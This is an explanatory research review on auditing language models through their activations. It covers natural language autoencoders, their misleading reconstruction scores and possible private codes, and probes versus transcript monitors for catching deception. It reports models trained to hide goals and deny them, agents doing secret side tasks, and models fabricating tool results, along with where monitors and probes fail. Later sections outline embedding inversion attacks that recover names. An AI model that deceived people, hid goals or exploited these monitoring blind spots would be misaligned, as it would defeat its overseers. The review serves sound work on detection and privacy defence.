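Following the same NLA through training avoids that problem. Bazzani and Mossing tracked 12 training runs for Qwen3-8B, three for each of four recipes, through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Every evaluation score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds, so better reconstruction is a reasonable sign of progress early on. After that, the scores moved in different directions.

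One evaluation tested whether the NLA could reveal hidden mathematical reasoning. The researchers told Qwen to answer thousands of problems immediately with a number, so any intermediate steps had to happen inside the model. The NLA described the last activation before the answer, and a judge model checked whether the description mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. Reconstruction kept improving as training continued, but scores on this test fell, as did scores for identifying the historical period of a prose excerpt. Scores for revealing concealed words and artificially injected concepts rose for most of the training, while scores for identifying a blogger's age stayed flat.

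The scores may have fallen because Bazzani and Mossing limited descriptions to 150 tokens, which left room for only some details. A description might mention the historical period early in training, then later drop it to make room for a more exact account of the last few words. Denamganaï describes a similar finding by Audrey Anurin, in which reinforcement learning raised FVE while the descriptions' success at revealing planted behaviours fell or fluctuated.

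### How well a quotation scores

An auditor usually has the text the model was reading, so a description that only repeats that text is of little use, though it can still score well. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that was given only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that received the activations from 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA.

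The auditor cares about how much the description adds to the text. Here the difference is 0.16, or 44% of the 0.36 that the 12 tokens left unexplained. This is only approximate, because a proper comparison needs a reconstructor that reads the tokens and the description together. Plain subtraction fails with question sets for the same reason. By the end of training, the copying had not clearly hurt results on the evaluations, so its main effect was to make the FVE misleading.

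In a quick informal experiment with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, one researcher warm-started the describer only by training it to repeat the last 64 tokens. It never learned to quote accurately. After reinforcement learning, it wrote loose imitations of each passage with invented details, and its FVE was 0.67, about the same as a standard NLA's.

Almost all the claims in an NLA's descriptions can be implausible with little loss in FVE. Denamganaï reviews an experiment in which the warm start taught an NLA to make implausible claims. After full training, its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA. A judge model rated 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard NLA's.

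### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld explain that a false description can rebuild an activation well because it only has to pick out the right activation, not be right about what the activation does. They imagine a description which states that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to locate the activation. If so, replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the reconstruction.

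Denamganaï tested this in October 2026 on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using one activation from each of 40 conversations. The test used the NLA's own reconstructor to turn descriptions into vectors, then checked which of two descriptions gave a vector closer to the true activation. Denamganaï first compared each conversation's description with eight descriptions of other conversations, and the conversation's own description was closer in all 320 comparisons.

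The next competitors were copies of the same description in which another model had changed one claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original now won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 conversations. The 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with guessing. Changing more claims hardly raised the original's win rate, which stayed between 56.4% and 64.4% with one, two or four false claims.

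The reason is partly geometric. The rebuilt vector already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the rebuilt vector by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the existing error. If we treat these angles as the sides of a right triangle, the new error is

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06

The false claim therefore adds only about 0.06 degrees, which matches what Denamganaï measured. Using the description of a different conversation adds almost 24 degrees. So training on reconstruction error puts strong pressure on an NLA to get the subject right and almost none to get any single claim right.

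The test may underrate the descriptions. Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original description is true, but NLAs invent many details, and there is no reason to expect a false original claim to win. Some details may also be missing from the activation, in which case no description could do better than chance on them.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) provides evidence that many details are missing from the activations. Dingeto used a released NLA for a Qwen2.5-7B model, changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and found that only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. This is a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control where the activation certainly encoded a topic, the score recovered it only 28% of the time. But probes on the activations were also about three times less accurate for specific facts than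 for the general subject. So when an NLA invents a name or a date, the activation may not have contained one.

Reconstruction depends somewhat on whether a description's claims are true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, although the pattern was unreliable for individual texts. Removing false claims related to the text also hurt it more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that we should expect this if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right subject, since true claims are usually the closest. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, which also suggests that reconstruction does little to make descriptions true.

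### Leakage makes the gap look too small

A reader may learn even less from a description than its FVE suggests, because the reconstructor can use information that the reader doesn't notice. This is a form of leakage, which is easier to see in concept bottleneck models like those trained on Waterbirds.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to training, which requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from carrying other information. For example, the score for "has red wings" could be 0.7 for red-winged birds photographed in a forest and 0.9 for those photographed at sea. Both scores mean yes, but the final classifier can use the difference to infer the background. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire image.

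Graded answers to questions about a text can leak information about its embedding in the same way. Suppose a linear classifier computes each answer from the text's opaque embedding e, giving a score sⱼ = wⱼ·e + bⱼ. If e has d entries, anyone who knows the classifiers and has d scores with linearly independent weights wⱼ can solve for e exactly. The residual gap would then be zero, even if every question were about sport. Rounding each score to yes or no removes most of this extra information, and the gap reappears.

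*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how large the effect can be. The table shows how often four concept bottleneck models identified the right species in bird photographs.

| How the model learned | Graded scores | Yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and species together | 70.8% | 65.0% |
| Concepts and species separately | 63.9% | 64.4% |

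All four models recognized the concepts with 95.6% accuracy. An ordinary classifier without concepts named the right species 91.9% of the time. With joint training, the concept models therefore appear to trail the ordinary classifier by 21.1 points when they use graded scores and 26.9 points when they use yes/no answers.

Graded scores had an advantage only when the model learned concepts and species together, which lets the final classifier influence what the scores contain. So leakage is a likely explanation for much of the 5.8-point difference. Some of the advantage could be legitimate, since a graded score can also reflect how sure the model is. On a second dataset, of animal photographs, graded scores were 1.6 points better even with separate training.

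Galliamov and colleagues also added a training penalty on how much the scores reveal about the image. This reduced leakage, and the accuracy of the joint model with graded scores rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. The nuisance view predicts this result, because removing the extra information should help if the model had been using it to fit quirks of the training images.

### Could the descriptions contain a private code?

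An NLA's describer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code that no reader would notice. The choice of "large" over "big", for instance, could signal the text's language to the reconstructor. FVE would then reflect information that the description does not convey to a person.

Researchers test for such codes by changing a description's wording while keeping its meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their snippets and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. Rewriting a description to make it coherent or summarizing it in two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but those changes also remove content.

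Denamganaï had another model paraphrase the descriptions and measured how far the rebuilt vector moved. The median paraphrase moved it 2.1% as far as substituting another conversation's description did. Shuffling all the words moved it 15.2%. The pair may therefore have some convention about word order, but shuffling also destroys much of a sentence's ordinary meaning.

These results make it unlikely that the tested NLAs rely heavily on a code in their choice of words. But a code could also consist of false claims, which a paraphrase would probably preserve. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the true content of every activation was known exactly. Private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. The describer gave false values for some details, and the reconstructor relied on them. Suppose a describer writes "sailor"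 whenever the main character is a baker. A good paraphrase would still say the character is a sailor, and the reconstructor would still recover that the character is a baker.

Dingeto exposed the codes by giving the descriptions to a second reconstructor that had not trained with the describer. For details that carried a code, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected it. Codes may develop more easily in such a simple setting, where a describer has only a few slots to fill, but the experiment shows that passing a paraphrase test does not rule them out.

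A small average drop can also hide exceptions. In Denamganaï's test, 5% of the paraphrases moved the rebuilt vector more than a quarter as far as another conversation's description would, and reading the paraphrases did not reveal which ones. If an NLA used a code only for rare content, destroying that code would hardly change the average FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not seen hidden codes emerge in their runs, but they think enough further training would probably produce them.

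### Structure in the reconstruction error

Reconstruction error would be less worrying if it were random noise. The best evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which also leave part of each activation unexplained. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger autoencoders also had high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones.

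Random noise would not be predictable in this way, but predictable error is not always important. If an autoencoder always made its reconstructions 10% too short, its error would be exactly 0.1h. A linear predictor would predict this error perfectly, but an auditor would learn nothing from it.

Errors of the same size can also have different effects, so an auditor can't judge an error by its size alone. In *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological* (2024), Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 with sparse autoencoders' reconstructions of them and, for comparison, with random vectors equally far from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about twice as much as the random vectors did, or more.

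### Measuring the loss that matters

A better measure would start from a task that the auditor cares about. Bazzani and Mossing, for example, gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible. They kept the cases in which Qwen made up a result without disclosing it, then had a judge model check whether the NLA's descriptions showed that Qwen had represented the result as made up. One description referred to "mock license records". The judge wrongly flagged only about 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts. The results varied too much between training runs to rank different NLAs, but a larger test of this kind could rank them.

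Researchers would need to compare the descriptions' detection rate with that of a probe trained on the same activations, because the activations themselves may lack the information. If the probe detects 90 of 100 fabrications and the descriptions reveal 60 at the same false-alarm rate, the descriptions miss at least 30 detectable fabrications. That is the residual gap for this task, and it could be the same whether the NLA's FVE is 0.6 or 0.9.

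Developers can also improve a task score without making descriptions more useful. When Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training, the descriptions became more accurate mainly by becoming vaguer. Applying the penalty only for a short phase at the end raised accuracy with much less vagueness, but it made the NLA less sensitive to injected concepts. Bazzani and Mossing recommend testing NLAs on a wide range of tasks.

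Tasks can only cover dangers that someone has thought of. To look for others, researchers could replace the original activation with the rebuilt vector, as in the test for nuisance. They should also try a random change of the same size, as Gurnee did, to find out whether losing the residual affects the model more.

The residual might still matter even if the behaviour stays the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a couplet that Opus 4.6 was planning to end with the word "rabbit". They edited the NLA's description to mention a mouse instead and replaced the original activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited description, but the rhyme did not change. Adding the difference between the edited and unedited vectors, at sufficient strength, changed the rhyme about half the time. The model may also have stored its plan at other layers or tokens, so that replacing one activation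 left enough of the plan intact to produce the original rhyme.

A model can also store information that has no effect on the behaviour under test. Dingeto trained a small language model to keep certain words easy to read from its activations, and found that altering this information hardly changed what the model did. An auditor who wants to know what drives a model's decisions could ignore such information. It would matter to an auditor who wants to know what private data the model holds, and who would need to test whether anyone can extract that data.

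Like FVE, both kinds of test can hide rare dangers if researchers report only averages. To look for them, researchers would need to find the prompts where removing the residual changes the model's behaviour most, and read what the model does on those prompts.

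## Cues of manipulation and deception

An auditor can ask a capable language model whether a transcript contains manipulation or deception. A probe or an NLA is useful only if it catches cases that model misses, or catches the same ones with less compute. How likely that is depends on whether the evidence is in the transcript. Flattery, a confident tone and neat formatting can sway a person, and all of them appear in the text. But a cue in the prompt can sway a model whose response never mentions it. A model can also state something it internally represents as false, and the transcript may look just like an honest one.

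Denamganaï argues that a monitor reading a model's internals can outperform one reading the transcript, but only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. An activation is a function h = f(x, θ), where x is everything the model has read so far and θ is its weights. If the answer to a question depends only on x, a perfect reader of x can answer it without the activation. The activation can therefore help such a reader only with questions that also depend on θ, such as whether the model acquired a certain goal in training.

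An activation can also help by containing an inference that the reader failed to make from the text. Qwen3-8B's activations helped in this way to identify essay writers' native language, but the more capable Opus 4.8 could infer it from the text.

### Wording that sways people

Developers train language models partly on preference data, and a reward model learns to predict which of two responses people will choose. If people choose a response for its tone or layout, later models may learn to write that way, so auditors want to know which features influence people's choices.

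Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, extracted such features from seven preference datasets. They computed an opaque embedding of each response in a pair and subtracted one from the other. A sparse autoencoder expressed the difference through 32 features, about four of which were active for any pair. GPT-5 named each feature after seeing five pairs in which that feature was strong. The researchers kept a name only if another model used it to judge new pairs and its judgments correlated with the feature's values. Finally, they predicted people's choices from the feature values.

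The features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same kind of data. Their improvement over chance was 67% of the reward model's and 84% of the full embeddings'. The 84% figure implies an AUC of about 0.70 for the embeddings, so about two-thirds of the gap between the features and the reward model was already present in the embeddings, before anyone extracted or named a feature.

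These percentages are probably higher than the names alone would produce, because the predictor used each feature's numerical value, which can contain information that the name doesn't. A fairer test would be to turn each name into a question, have a language model answer the questions, and predict people's choices from the answers alone.

The table shows by how many percentage points some of the named features changed a response's predicted chance of winning. Movva and colleagues held length constant because its influence is well known, so they give no comparable figure for it.

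| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | optimistic, with no criticism | +12 |
| HH-RLHF | uncertain or evasive instead of direct | −14 |
| Reddit | definitive and unqualified | +8 |
| PRISM | definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8 |

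Formatting has some of the largest effects. Confidence helps in some datasets and hurts in PRISM, where people were encouraged to discuss contentious topics. Movva and colleagues don't highlight any effect of flattery or agreement with the user, and the closest effect they do highlight is that of optimism without criticism.

Feature names transfer between datasets better than the features' effects do. A flippant joke makes a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. An effect can also be an artifact. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowers a response's chances of being preferred by 34 points, apparently because the topic had little to do with what users had asked.

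Feature names can still help developers fix a dataset. LMArena voters often preferred a harmful answer to a refusal, so Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data got 46.2% of safety questions right, up from 8.9% (guessing would give 25%), and did no worse on other topics.

Other researchers have taken named features from a model's activations instead of from text embeddings. *SparseRM* (2025) lists the features of Gemma-2-9B that best predict preferences on a truthfulness dataset, including one named "WRONG, untrue remarks" and another about joking and pranks. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), features for structured technical content and for ethical considerations are associated with human approval. An auditor could turn most of these names into questions about the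 text. So when a question set misses wording that sways people, it seems to be mostly because nobody has asked about that wording yet.

### Cues that sway the model

A transcript shows that a cue was present but not whether it changed the answer. If a user states a false belief and the model agrees, the model may have been flattering the user, or it may have made the same mistake on its own. Running the model again without the cue can show which happened.

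Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA descriptions could show if a mark had influenced a model's answer, without rerunning the question. In each case, Qwen3-8B saw 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. The researchers kept cases in which Qwen got the last question wrong, then asked it again without the mark. The mark had influenced Qwen if it now answered correctly, and had not if it gave the same wrong answer. They collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. A judge model read the NLA's description of the activation at the last mark, along with 48 labelled examples, and estimated the probability that the mark had influenced Qwen.

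Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of NLA training. Changes that helped with most other tasks, such as giving the describer activations from many layers, didn't help here. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under a different prompt.

They compared NLAs only with one another on this test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, made the comparison with a reader of the transcript. They ran models on prompts that came mostly from real users, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected behaviour and edit the prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30.

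The researchers turned each such experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15. An AI agent estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of an interpretability tool. The table gives the agents' AUCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

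| Agent | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two tools clearly lowered Gemini's. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, and more tool calls or more token positions made no difference.

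The agents did take the tools into account. With the NLA, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, mostly toward expecting no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. In one case, Gemma filled in "xqc" as the name of a streaming channel because another tool in the prompt had "xqc" as a default value. The NLA's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity. Opus then wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect.

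The descriptions usually mentioned both the cue and the behaviour, but only 3 of the 479 true claims had a description stating that the cue caused the behaviour. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information. But adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUC by only 0.001, because Opus had already picked up nearly all of that information from the text.

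This is strong evidence about ordinary behaviour that the prompt causes, but weaker evidence about hidden aims. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the same kinds of tools have helped with models trained to keep a secret, which stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt. They also selected behaviour that an edit to the prompt could explain, which may favour readers of the transcript.

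The transcript doesn't always show what influenced a model's answer either. Karvonen and colleagues also gave models posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly, with the user's own opinion added at the end. From the transcripts, Opus 4.8 identified 67% of the cases in which the opinion had changed Qwen3-8B's verdict and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. For the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, it identified only 32% and wrongly flagged 3%. Some of the missed cases may be detectable from activations, but nobody knows how many. An auditor who can rerun the model can remove the opinion and see whether the verdict changes.

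Karvonen and colleagues also question whether NLAs are needed to come up with explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had said it was hard to imagine what question would have led them to the mistranslated training data behind Opus 4.6's replies in Russian. When given only a description of the behaviour and allowed five guesses, Opus 4.1 named that cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. However, the researchers who wrote the description already knew the cause, which may have affected what they included.

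### Whether descriptions of activations add anything to the text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) looked for the same redundancy in two older ways of describing activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model's processing of a new prompt and lets the model continue. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. Earlier studies had tested both methods by, for example, taking activations from a text that named a country and asking what currency the country uses. Li and colleagues gave the text itself to an ordinary copy of the model and asked it the same questions. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

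| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Good scores on these questions therefore don't show that a method reveals anything about the model beyond the text the model has read. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as LIT on most of the questions, so LIT could also have been recovering the text and answering from it.

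For a stricter test, they taught a model facts about invented people, such as a favourite food, and then tried to read those facts from its activations. When the names and the facts were both made up, LIT and Patchscopes got nothing right. The researchers then taught the facts to the describing model instead of the model under study. A faithful description should not have contained them, but LIT gave the "correct" favourite food 45% of the time. With at most ten possible foods, guessing would have been right about 10% of the time, so the describing model was evidently answering from its own knowledge.

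Li and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter models and didn't test NLAs. Newer methods can sometimes do better, as activation oracles did on similar questions about invented people. But an auditor has to compare a description with the text before concluding that it reveals anything the text doesn't.

### Lies that the transcript reveals

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of statement that a model believes to be false. A contextual falsehood contradicts something earlier in the transcript, as when a model reports a successful search after the search tool has failed. An introspective falsehood leaves no such contradiction, so identifying it requires knowing what the model believes.

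The fabrications that Bazzani and Mossing collected look contextual, because Qwen made up results after a tool broke. Across 62 tasks, they found that descriptions revealed the fabrication about equally often throughout the made-up passage. Averaging the activations over several tokens made it easier to detect, as long as the tokens all came from that passage. This could reduce the computation needed to use NLAs on long transcripts. But a reader who sees the tool fail can also notice the fabrication, and Bazzani and Mossing didn't compare the NLA with such a reader.

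In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), simple probes on Llama 3.3 70B distinguished honest from deceptive responses with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999. Apollo Research reports that the best probe did about as well as GPT-4o reading the same transcripts, although the team had spent more effort improving the probes. Some probes also raised false alarms when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception.

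Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to improve on this with more data and larger probes. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, nearly all contextual, and trained probes that combine information from many tokens and six layers. They then monitored AI agents doing computer tasks, some of which had been told to secretly do a second task. After every step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". Competing monitors read the transcript up to the same step. The table shows the best AUC for each kind of monitor.

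| Test | Probe | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, 700 runs | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena, 3,140 runs | 0.980 | 0.976 |

These small differences can matter when an auditor can tolerate few false alarms. At a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than a text monitor that used the language model Kimi K3. Probes also cost far less to run.

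The comparison favoured the probes, and part of their lead may come from differences in the information each monitor had. The agents had seen the instructions for the secret task, so the agents' activations could reflect those instructions, while the text monitors saw neither the system prompt nor the agents' reasoning. But detecting the instructions would not have been enough, because the probes also had to separate suspicious steps from earlier, innocent steps in the same run. The question used in BashArena also asked specifically about a hidden side task, because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long runs.

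### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

The case for reading internals is clearest when two models give the same denial and only one is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, removed the reasoning, and used probes to try to separate false denials from true ones. A reader who doesn't know how the models were trained has no basis for telling these denials apart. The probes had AUCs between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics.

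But the auditor might not need a probe to get this information. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and measured how strongly it leaned toward yes or no, regardless of which answer it would have given. This measure had a median AUC of 0.913, slightly above the 0.908 of their most flexible probe. The probabilities behind the model's answer contained information that the stated answer left out, so a question-based embedding that records those probabilities could include it.

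Earlier probes had done much worse on seven of the eight models. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built those seven and several others for *Did you lie?*, and checked that each model's reasoning showed it knew what it was denying. They also tested detectors on models that had only been told to lie. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognized as honest, so 0.5 is chance.

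| Detector | Instructed to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the drop came from thresholds that no longer fitted. Apollo Research's probe still had an AUC of 0.75 on the trained models, so it often ranked lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations put most lies and honest answers on the same side. It is easy to set a threshold wrongly even without such a shift. The original deception study reported that its probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold, and when they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2%.

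To test whether training or the subject of the lies caused the rest of the drop, they instructed unmodified models to hide a belief about the user's gender, as some of the trained models did. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these models, so training probably caused its decline. The other two detectors fell to near chance even on the unmodified models, which suggests they didn't generalize to this kind of lie.

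A judge model that read the reasoning as well as the answers scored 0.82 on the trained models, better than every detector in the table. It scored this well partly because the researchers kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues selected their cases in a similar way, so neither study shows how well probes detect a belief that never appears in a model's reasoning.

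It isn't clear why the newer probes did so much better on the same models. Larger probes and more varied training data may have helped. But the models' leaning toward yes or no did equally well without any probe, so the way Hollinsworth and colleagues selected the cases and asked about them may also have made them easier.

A probe that detects one kind of deception may not detect another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that a single general-purpose probe raised AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception could have raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is a best case because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results, whereas an auditor would have to know in advance which kind of deception to expect.

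Even within one model, a probe may work only in certain conversations. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their eighth model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with free users. When the system prompt described a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials, with 2% false alarms. When it described a free user, the probe caught only 2%. The researchers suggest that in those conversations the model may not have represented itself as having the goal. An auditor who tested only conversations with free users would have found nothing in the transcripts and almost nothing in the activations.

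## Names, authors and memorized text

Names, phone numbers and exact wording are the clearest examples of content that general questions miss. A question set might record that a letter mentions a patient, a diagnosis and a hospital, but it almost certainly won't record which patient. That omission doesn't matter to a researcher sorting letters by topic, but the patient's name may be almost all an auditor needs to trace a data leak.

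### How many questions a name would take

One bit is the information in a yes/no answer when both answers are equally likely. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes log₂(8 × 10⁹) ≈ 32.9 bits, so 33 questions would be enough if each one split the remaining people in half. Most questions are less even than that. When a share p of the answers are yes, an answer gives on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

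A question that gets a yes 5% of the time provides an average of 0.216 + 0.070 ≈ 0.286 bits. Singling out one person would take 32.9 / 0.286 ≈ 115 such questions if they were independent, meaning that no answer helped predict another. Overlapping questions and wrong answers would raise that number.

Large question sets easily exceed 115. CQG-MBQA has 9,614 questions, and about 12% of the answers are yes, so each question gives at most 0.53 bits and the full set at most roughly 5,000. Overlap between questions must reduce this a great deal, but telling 8.8 million passages apart takes only about 23 bits, so a long list of answers can identify a text. Someone who already had a copy of the letter could answer the same questions about it and look for a match, but they couldn't work out the patient's name from the answers alone, because none of the questions was about it.

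The methods for choosing questions make this almost inevitable. CQG-MBQA looks for questions whose answer is yes throughout a cluster of similar texts, which rules out asking about a name that appears in only one letter. QA-Emb prunes questions that don't help prediction, and a question whose answer is nearly always no rarely helps. If a name appears in one text in a million, asking about it gives 0.00002 bits on average, although a yes gives about 20 bits.

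An open question such as "Who does this letter mention?" can return a whole name in one answer. Even a birth date, if birthdays are spread evenly over 80 years, carries almost 15 bits, about as much as 52 independent yes/no questions that each have a 5% chance of a yes. But a question-based embedding can't store such an answer, because each entry holds only a yes, a no or a rating.

### Rebuilding text from its embedding

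*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can often recover a text from its embedding. Many companies store embeddings of documents in databases, and some have assumed that this was impossible. The paper's system, Vec2Text, guesses a text, computes the guess's embedding, and compares it with the target embedding. A trained model then uses the difference to correct the guess, and the cycle repeats. The attacker needs to be able to run the same encoder but doesn't need to see its weights.

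Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly. It did worse on an OpenAI encoder, recovering 60.9% of 32-token passages and 8.0% of passages averaging about 81 tokens. The researchers also tried it on short extracts from hospital notes in which fake names replaced the patients' real ones.

| Recovered from hospital notes | First guess | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| First names | 40.0% | 94.2% |
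| Last names | 27.8% | 95.3% |
| Full names | 10.8% | 89.2% |
| Entire extract, exactly | 0% | 26.0% |

The names were recovered far more reliably than the notes around them. Extracting them took work, though, because the first guess was correct for only about one full name in nine.

Adding a small amount of random noise to the embeddings cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value but lowered search performance by only about 2%. A search tool only has to rank existing passages, which takes much less precision than spelling out a name, so the small drop doesn't show that names contribute little to an embedding's success at search.

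Later attacks need less access. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presented a method that recovers the main meaning of a text without training a new model for each encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a later method, Zero2Text, which needs no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, though the attacker must still be able to query the encoder.

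*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement too. Its system learns to translate vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one by matching the overall shape of two collections of embeddings. The attacker can then apply existing methods to the translated vectors. GPT-4o judged that the reconstructions revealed some information about as many as 80% of the emails in a sample of 50 from the energy company Enron. The reconstructions sometimes included names of people and companies, but the 80% counts any information at all. For example, the reconstruction of one email about an expense report was a vague line about an "upcoming expense statement".

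Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested Vec2Text on newer commercial encoders, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalization, Vec2Text recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small embeddings. Many health questions follow a template, which may have made them easier to recover.

The same test recovered only 14.8% and 11.1% from GTR-base, the encoder from which Morris and colleagues recovered 92%. The texts were different, and Elaasar and Lopes allowed five corrections and followed one guess at a time, whereas Morris and colleagues used 50 corrections and followed several guesses at once. A low recovery rate may therefore reflect a brief attack more than a safe encoder. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often names or numbers were recovered, so their results don't update the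 89% figure for full names.

### Names inside a language model

A language model's activations preserve its input even more completely. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about initialization and training, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. That one activation therefore identifies the whole prompt in principle, but the paper leaves the problem of recovering the prompt from it efficiently for future work.

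Their algorithm uses the activations at every token instead. It tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a related method on GPT-2 small and recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. Most of the errors involved common words such as "the" and "of", whose vectors are so close together that a tiny error leads to the wrong word. Names, technical terms and digits have more distinctive vectors, and the method recovered them more reliably.

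NLA descriptions tend to fail in the opposite way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model check the claims in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations against the text that Opus had read. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about details such as names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description had the right subject but included a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that wasn't in the passage. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

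The inversion algorithm has much more information than an NLA. It uses the model's weights and the activation at every token, and it can check each guess exactly. An NLA gets only one activation, often from a token some distance after the name, and that activation may contain very little information about the name.

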